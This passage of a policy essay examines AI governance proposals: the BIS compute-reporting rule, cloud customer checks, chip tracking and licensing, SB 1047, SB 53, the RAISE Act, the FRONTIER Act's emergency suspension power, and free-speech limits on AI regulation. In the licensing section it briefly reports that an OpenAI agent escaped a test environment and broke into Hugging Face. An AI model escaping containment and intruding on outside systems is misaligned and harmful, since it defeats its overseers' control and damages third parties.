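The reporting duty applied to any person or organization in the United States, including universities, but BIS estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Officials would update the thresholds as technology advanced, which BIS said might limit how many more companies had to report. The rule did not let BIS stop a training run. Companies' answers would be confidential unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defense.

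The proposal was open-ended in one way that should bother a civil libertarian. The list of topics was a minimum, and BIS could also ask for "other information" about safety or national security, so a company would have had little idea what it might be asked the next quarter.

Several longtermist-funded bodies sent official comments, and most of them wanted more reporting. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) asked for extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened between the quarterly dates. *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, proposed fuller reports on safety tests, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the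 think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also asked for a voluntary channel for employees and outsiders. These requests would give the government more information about a small industry, made up of developers, their staff and the owners of a great many chips, but not about the public.

Business groups objected to the burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought BIS had not justified quarterly reports and recommended annual ones.

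President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule. The federal reporting duty lapsed with the order, although a California safety law that took effect in 2026 uses the same 10²⁶ figure. The Defense Production Act remains law, so a later president could demand such reports again without asking Congress. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that had drafted a much tougher model bill, supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. Explicit authorization would make the reporting system more accountable, because legislators would have to vote on what BIS may ask.

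The reasoning behind such requests is sometimes more alarming than the requests. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* argues that a government which accepts that transformative AI may come soon should regard "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" as worth the downsides. Critics have long said that longtermism leads to this kind of reasoning. But the paper recommends reporting duties, whistleblower protection, the capacity to test models before release, and flexible legal definitions, and it aims to avoid overregulation in the short term. A libertarian could still object that the government would collect the information partly in order to regulate later, which the paper says openly.

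The European Union does have a reporting duty in force, with a threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", though the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. European courts can review those decisions. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models, so longtermists are partly responsible for these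 rules, but the power to withdraw dangerous products is common in European law.

### Three developers compared

To see whom these thresholds would catch, a reader can estimate the size of a training run from four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose they average 40 percent of the peak. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

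Three hypothetical American developers use H100s in the United States. A university laboratory uses 64 of them for 30 days, which comes to 64 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds, or about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. A start-up rents 4,000 chips for 90 days and reaches 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A frontier company runs 150,000 for 90 days and reaches 4.7 × 10²⁶.

| Duty | University laboratory | Start-up | Frontier company |
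|---|---|---|---|
| Report the run to BIS, above 10²⁶ FLOP (2024 proposal, never in force) | No | No | Yes |
| Report the cluster to BIS, above 10²⁰ operations per second (same proposal) | No | No | Yes, at 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Notify the European Commission, above 10²⁵ FLOP (in force) | No | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Have chips' locations verified (Chip Security Act, not yet law) | No, because its chips are in the United States | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |

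The start-up falls between the American and European thresholds, so whether a company of its size has to deal with a regulator depends on where the threshold is set. Better training methods may also let a company build a frontier model below either threshold. An individual would not cross either one by accident, since a single H100 would take about 7,900 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The laboratory could have had to report its training if it studied biology. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and BIS planned a separate survey for them. With the same 64 chips, the laboratory would pass that threshold after 46 days. A professor might reasonably find this intrusive, but the lower threshold was set because of the risk of biological weapons, and the order still only required reporting.

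### Checks by cloud providers

The American proposal and the European law both depend on developers to report themselves, and a developer with something to hide could choose not to. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which know how much each customer uses. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that the US government enlist those companies. At the time, Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a longtermist-funded research institute.

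Egan and Heim based their proposal on banking rules. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to pick out the development of frontier models. Cloud providers would identify the customer behind any account that exceeded it, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. Officials would update the threshold as technology changed. A provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter can't easily recover a chip, and Egan and Heim considered this an advantage over restricting chip sales.

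The scheme would monitor far fewer people than bank reporting does, since few customers rent thousands of chips at once. But it goes further than reporting because it can lead to customers being refused service. A start-up that loses its computing halfway through a training run may not survive long enough to win an appeal, so a bill based on the paper would need a fast appeals process.

The American government has mostly pursued identity checks on cloud customers for other reasons. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer bought. The proposal drew on Trump's 2021 order against foreign hackers as well as Biden's AI order. It would have affected many more people than Egan and Heim's plan, and providers would probably have had to question Americans too to find out which customers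 were foreign.

A narrower rule has been in force since November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with), or roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

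If the start-up in the example had a Chinese parent, its 4,000 rented chips would put it well over the limit. The rule therefore requires suppliers and data centers to investigate who owns their customers. Unlike the 2024 reporting proposal or a bank's cash report, it also forbids transactions. Its stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips abroad, which concerns many people who have no interest in longtermism.

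### Tracking chips after the sale

Checks on cloud customers miss anyone who owns chips outright. A chip registry would cover these owners by recording who holds each advanced chip and requiring an update whenever one changes hands. The Future of Life Institute asked BIS for such a registry in 2024, and that year's model bill included one. The Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, similarly suggested that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip was exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner abroad (CNAS 2025).

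A registry can show who is supposed to have a chip but not what the chip is doing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposes a way to check. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. The developer would keep enough records of the training run to prove to an inspector how it had produced that snapshot. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock. Shavit designed the system to keep developers' models and data confidential and to leave consumer devices alone. This is a research proposal. A government that adopted it would learn much more about AI companies than BIS asked for in 2024, because inspectors could check the companies' answers.

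Legislators have concentrated on the simpler task of tracking where chips are. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had already hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert.

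Location verification would do this openly and for every exported chip of a certain kind. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method, which relies on timing. A trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. If the reply arrives 2 milliseconds later, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away, since light covers 600 kilometers in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so 300 kilometers is an upper limit. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

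Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy helped found, compared this method with GPS, video inspections, inventory software and other options. Tavenner reports that only timed signals and physical inspections met the researchers' standards for accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

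The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). As of December 4 it was not yet law, but according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

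In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a way to check whether exported data-center chips had been illegally diverted. Exporters could use timed signals, but the department could also accept periodic inspections or statements from a reliable company that controls the chips. The amendment excludes chips inside the United States and chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

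Industry groups called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia then voluntarily adopted part of the idea, announcing on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its software to prove where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the records feed into BIS audits.

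Longtermist-funded organizations supplied research on how to meet the political demand for these measures, but they did not create that demand. Open Philanthropy has also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm campaigns for the bill. The conservative Heritage Foundation supports the bill too, in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, so it can't be attributed to longtermism alone.

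### Data about firms and data about people

The five questions have different answers for each measure:

| Question | 2024 reporting proposal | Egan and Heim's cloud checks | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Developers and cluster owners, at most about 15 companies at the time | Customers who rent very large amounts of computing | Holders of American data-center chips abroad |
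| What is collected | Training plans, security, ownership of models, test results | Customers' identities and use of computing | Chips' locations and current end-users |
| What triggers it | A threshold that officials update | A threshold that officials update | The export of a covered chip |
| What officials can forbid or seize | Nothing | They could have a provider cut off a customer | Nothing new, but existing export penalties apply |
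| Who reviews it, and when it ends | No special review or end date | Government and industry would work out the details | Reports to Congress for several years; no end date |

These measures collect facts about companies and hardware, not about the conduct or communications of a whole population, so they are not mass surveillance. They therefore count against Torres's prediction that longtermists will ask for powers over everybody. The privacy objections to chip tracking still deserve an answer, because some end-users are individuals and a data center serves many people.

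Supporters of the Chip Security Act have answered them too confidently. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says timed signals would place a chip only to within about 50 miles and would reveal nothing about what it was computing. That is a good reply to the fear that officials could read people's work. It also says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department keep its own record of each covered chip's location and current end-user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information. Such a record would be a government registry, even if it covered only exported chips.

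Foreign customers might object more strongly than Americans, because the record would be about them and belong to another country's government. Transformer reports a worry that mandatory tracking could drive them toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The bill's supporters reply that the United States could approve more exports if it had a way to detect smuggling. Both effects are plausible, and a foreign buyer may well accept a tracked chip if the alternative is no chip.

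Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore would show the same location whether it was serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. To tell the two apart, officials would have to find out who is using the chip, which the November rule on remote access requires suppliers to do. Location data alone intrudes very little on privacy but leaves a large gap in enforcement, and closing that gap means collecting more information about customers.

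The bill's weakest point is judicial review. It would put chip tracking under a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court. Congress would get annual reports for a few years, and the department would have to consult the public while writing the rules. But a company that thought an order unreasonable would have fewer remedies than it has against most American regulators. This weakness comes from export-control law and predates the campaign for AI safety, but an organization that endorses the bill also endorses the weakness.

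### Switching chips off from a distance

A chip that can prove its identity to a remote server might also accept commands from one. Muehlhauser's 2023 list included chips that somebody could shut down remotely in an emergency, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that location features "could unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators". Nvidia says its chips should have no back doors, kill switches or spyware. A hacker who found such a switch could disable a hospital's or a bank's computers, and a government could use it to punish a company or a country.

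The best-known design is in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security. They propose that data-center chips carry a digital operating license that the holder must renew periodically. If the holder breaks the rules, for example by smuggling the chip, the issuer can refuse to renew the license, and the chip stops working properly. Aarne and colleagues argue that this needs neither secret monitoring of users nor a back door, because the chip only checks whether its license is valid.

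Their reply answers the objection about privacy but not the one about power. Whoever renews the licenses can turn off the chips by letting the licenses expire, which is slower than a kill switch but just as effective. Thousands of businesses and publishers that have broken no rule may use the same cloud data center as an offender, and they would lose service too. A law creating such licenses would at least have to require notice before a refusal and keep the chips running while a court heard an appeal.

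CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but Huizenga's text is weaker. It provides that nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* the Commerce Department to require a mechanism such as a kill switch, and a department can often do things Congress has not directed it to do. The text also orders the department to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and allows it to require improved security mechanisms later. A judge might read the two provisions together as a ban, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing that the department *may not* require any mechanism that disables a chip.

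## Licensing and safety duties for frontier AI developers

A government that knows who is training a large model still has to decide what to require of the developer. American law already imposes three kinds of requirements on companies whose products can hurt people. A food company must print the ingredients on the packet. A carmaker must meet safety standards, but it certifies its own cars, and officials intervene if they later find a defect. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

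AI laws can work at the same three levels. A disclosure law requires a developer to publish its safety plans and report accidents. A law can also impose duties, such as testing a model or protecting it from theft, and let a court punish a developer that neglects them. Licensing is the strictest level and the only one that requires a developer to get a public authority's approval before it begins. Libertarian critics predict that longtermists will ask for licensing.

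Most bills that longtermist-backed sponsors have put before legislatures belong to the first two levels. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws, while California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed duties. The federal FRONTIER Act of 2026 combines disclosure and audits with a power to suspend a model in an emergency. A Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal comes closer to licensing. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp 2026) describes it as requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. Proposals for actual licensing appear in Muehlhauser's list, in research papers, and in a model bill that the Center for AI Policy wrote in 2024.

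### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for licensing. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and its 24 authors, not all of whom endorsed every claim, included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

The paper describes three problems. A model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect and may not notice. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. And models spread quickly. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Nobody can recall weights that have been widely copied, so a fine may come too late to prevent the harm.

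Anderljung and colleagues would nevertheless begin with safety standards and reporting. To make companies follow the standards, a government could encourage voluntary certification, give a regulator power to fine offenders, or require licenses. They thought licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker methods look inadequate. They warned that licensing might be out of proportion to the risk from the models of 2023.

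Governments could require a license to release a model, as they do for drugs, or to develop one. Licensing development is less common, but it has precedents. Experimental aircraft need special certificates, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs must register. The paper's two main reasons for licensing development are that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. Before starting a training run, a developer might have to show that its security was good enough and assess the risks.

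An accident in July 2026 strengthened the second reason. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, running partly on an unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. But OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, and a licensing official might have approved that.

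Licensing has also appealed to people with no sympathy for longtermism. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at attacking computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that senior Trump administration officials then considered mandatory FDA-style licensing. The administration settled on voluntary tests instead, and in July a White House official said of a new OpenAI model that "no such permission is required or granted".

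### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In California an outside organization can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had three such sponsors. One was CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Another was Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode, which has received grants from the Future of Life Institute. The third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns on economic inequality and has no particular interest in the far future. Since two of the three sponsors had longtermist funding, the bill is strong evidence of what such groups want.

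The bill's final text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required annual outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

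The bill would not have required developers to get government approval in advance. An early version would have created a state agency for frontier models and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but Wiener removed both provisions in August 2024. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could have sued for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

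These penalties would have been large. The hypothetical company that trains a model on 150,000 H100 chips for 90 days would use 324 million chip-hours, which would cost $648 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A first violation could have cost the company about $65 million and a later one about $194 million. A developer might reasonably have complained that it could not know beforehand which risks a court would call unreasonable, although American companies face similarly vague standards in negligence suits.

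Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people would use them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, whose head, Nick Beckstead, wrote one of longtermism's founding texts as his doctoral thesis. No American law better shows what longtermists will accept in practice. Every developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on the model when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law protects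 employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of what the hypothetical company could have owed under SB 1047.

SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, and a company can write itself an undemanding plan. For example, Bullock says Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a barebones document, and sees no realistic way for California to make the company add to it.

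New York scaled back its RAISE Act in a similar way. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, and Encode campaigned for it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced most of the text with language close to California's and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

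Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which adds outside audits. Anthropic was the first major AI company to endorse it, according to Lau and colleagues. Because the companies choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them as little trouble as possible, and he doubts that Illinois has the staff to prevent this.

### The federal drafts of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers would face federal disclosure rules and audits. In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Overriding state authority in this way is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint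 that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He works at the Institute for Law & AI, which began as the Legal Priorities Project, an organization founded on longtermist ideas. He objected to the draft's preemption of state laws. Judges would probably consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording, so the draft could override both the state safety laws and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also block stronger state laws that legislators might pass in 2027 or 2028.

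Seven weeks later Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It sorts developers into three groups, and each larger group also has the duties of the smaller ones:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has begun training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
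| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Retain a federally licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months |

Registration differs from a license because nothing in the bill lets an official refuse a complete registration statement, which contains only names, addresses and major owners. A large developer still "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file. The bill does require licenses for the auditors of very large developers, partly to keep them independent of the AI industry. These auditors judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models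 to outweigh their catastrophic risks. A company must answer their recommendations within 14 days and can be fined up to $1 million a day if it doesn't. The bill sets no express penalty for rejecting the recommendations, so much would depend on later regulations.

The new official in charge, an under secretary of commerce, may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller models. This addresses the fear that a threshold meant for data centers will eventually be lowered to cover machines in people's homes.

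The bill's preemption is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. States could not set their own requirements for developers on disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption targets. The bill would therefore displace laws that longtermist-backed sponsors worked to pass.

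Neither the draft nor the bill can be credited to those sponsors. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes the six members of Congress and lists no outside supporters. The Alliance for Secure AI, where Knapp works, welcomed the bill as a serious proposal but urged Congress not to let a fight over preemption defeat it. Encode had opposed an attempt in 2025 to override state AI laws, as had many groups with no link to longtermism. Check My Ads, which monitors online advertising, later published a letter to congressional leaders making a similar case against a federal draft. According to the letter, preemption would work even if it failed in court, because the cost of litigation would deter state attorneys general.

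This resistance fits poorly with Sankar's picture of a Leninist vanguard, which would presumably welcome a single national regulator. But a less flattering explanation for the resistance is that AI safety advocates have found state laws much easier to pass than federal ones, and Bullock expects tougher state laws as the risks become harder to deny.

The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On September 17, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor.

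### Suspending a model in an emergency

The most coercive part of the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides in writing that there is no time.
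2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, which lapses after 45 days at most.
3. To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed any number of times, each time on new findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C., which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

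Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

These safeguards are better than those in many emergency laws. The bill would also take power away from the executive by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department had less suitable tools in June 2026, when it used export controls against an Anthropic model.

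Civil libertarians could still raise two objections. First, for up to 45 days a company could appeal to a judge only by claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional, and its hearing would be before the secretary or someone the secretary appoints. Second, the definitions are loose. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the *risk* to exist now, although the disaster might be years away. The Siracusa Principles don't apply here, because they cover suspensions of human rights, but they were written to prevent the same shift from imminent danger to feared danger. Congress could fix this by requiring the *harm* to be imminent.

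The five questions show where the federal bill departs from the California ones:

| Question | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | FRONTIER Act, not yet law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | Developers of the costliest models, and customers renting huge amounts of computing | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| What is collected | Safety plans, audits, incidents, cloud customers' identities | Safety plans, model reports, incidents | The same as SB 53, plus audits and the names of major owners |
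| What triggers it | Size and cost of training | Size of training, with more duties above a revenue threshold | Size of training, revenue and spending; a finding of imminent risk for a suspension |
| What officials can forbid or seize | A court could enforce the ban on unreasonably risky releases | No power to stop a release for being dangerous | The secretary can suspend a model |
| Who reviews it, and when it ends | Courts; no end date | Courts; no end date | A hearing, then a court; orders expire but the law does not |

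None of the three collects information about the general public, so they don't support Torres's prediction. The FRONTIER Act partly supports the libertarian prediction about emergency powers, but there is little evidence that longtermist organizations asked for those powers in this bill.

### Whether a model is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and people who publish software have sometimes won its protection. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) ask how courts would treat a license requirement for training or releasing models, and a secrecy regime that would let the government classify AI research as it does nuclear weapons research. Scher works at MIRI. MIRI's page about the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), says that Mark, who did most of the work, is not an employee and that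 the analysis is only a starting point.

Free speech law may protect some parts of an AI system and not others. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export his encryption program. Courts sided with him because the code communicated his ideas, though the case left no binding precedent. Engineers likewise write, read and discuss training algorithms, so Mark and Scher think judges would probably protect those. They think judges would probably not protect a model's weights, which are trillions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine and that nobody reads for their ideas.

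A model's output is harder to classify. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it as the user's amplified speech, partly because listeners have a right to receive ideas, but not to treat the model as a speaker with its own rights. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who has advised the Center for AI Safety, rejects that protection. He argues that the output is nobody's speech, because the model has no constitutional rights, the developer doesn't know what it will write, and the user has asked a question without composing the answer. TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes much regulation of technology, argues that the First Amendment does protect AI outputs. Salib's argument is persuasive when a model acts for hours on a vague instruction, but much less so when somebody uses a model to draft and polish a political pamphlet. A court would be very unlikely to let a state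 ban the pamphlet because software had helped write it.

If Salib is right, most safety rules would face fairly lenient review. On TechFreedom's view, a rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon restricts speech because of its content, so the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive that test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher are less sure about rules against AI escaping human control, which some judges might find too speculative. They also acknowledge that safety training can shift a model's political slant, which would give critics a plausible complaint of censorship.

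A license raises a further problem because it stops people before they publish. Lawyers call this prior restraint, and American courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. But they tolerate permit systems if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, the applicant can go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. They are more lenient when the decision doesn't depend on what the applicant wants to say. A well-written AI license could probably meet these conditions. If courts decided that releasing a model is speech, the 45-day wait for a judge in the FRONTIER Act might not meet them.

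Classifying research is much more open to legal challenge than licensing, because it forbids scientists to tell other people what they have learned, whereas a license controls a product that does something. Mark and Scher call classification a "classic prior restraint", which the government can justify only by showing that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1971 the government failed that test when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar material. The government could point to the bomb's proven destructive power, but Mark and Scher concede that it had no comparable evidence about AI.

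Research classification is a better example than any of the bills for critics who worry about suspended liberties. A scientist barred from publishing a discovery about machine learning would lose an ordinary freedom, regardless of the size of any data center involved. Mark and Scher say they do not specifically endorse giving priority to either policy, but their summary calls both "sound policies for restricting dangerous AI". Their work is a research paper that MIRI supervised, however, rather than a bill.

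Disclosure laws can also conflict with the First Amendment, since they compel companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. AI safety plans are more like factual product warnings, which courts usually allow, but SB 53 and laws modeled on it could face a similar challenge.

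### Large companies and open models

Licensing might also harm liberty by leaving a few companies in control of a technology that everyone depends on. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new one, and officials who rely on the industry for expertise may come to serve its interests. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and they suggest subsidies for smaller developers and waiting periods before regulators can take jobs in the industry. Several of the people who made this case for licensing worked for the companies that might benefit.

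The bills deal with the problem mainly through thresholds, which would spare the hypothetical start-up that rents its chips any duties under SB 1047, SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. The companies' behavior is also evidence against the idea that these bills were designed to protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic offered only qualified support after amendments. By 2026, however, Anthropic was backing successively stronger state laws, so Gyauch-Lewis's suspicion that rules may suit some rich companies better than others remains plausible.

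Thresholds don't help people who build on open models, whose weights anyone can download. A small company may be exempt from a law and still suffer if the law leads Meta or another large developer to stop releasing weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made this argument against SB 1047, warning that it would hurt universities and small developers. The final text reduced the problem by requiring shutdown only of copies that the developer still controlled, but developers would still have had to consider what strangers might do with the other copies. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, urged the Trump administration not to restrict open models. They argued that limits would consolidate power among a few developers, which may be true even though many of these companies profit from open models.

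Emergency orders only partly restrict the use of open models. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a suspended model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A hobbyist who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone could apparently keep using the model. This protects the hobbyist's liberty but defeats much of the order's purpose, so a government that took the danger seriously would have a reason to act before a model is released.

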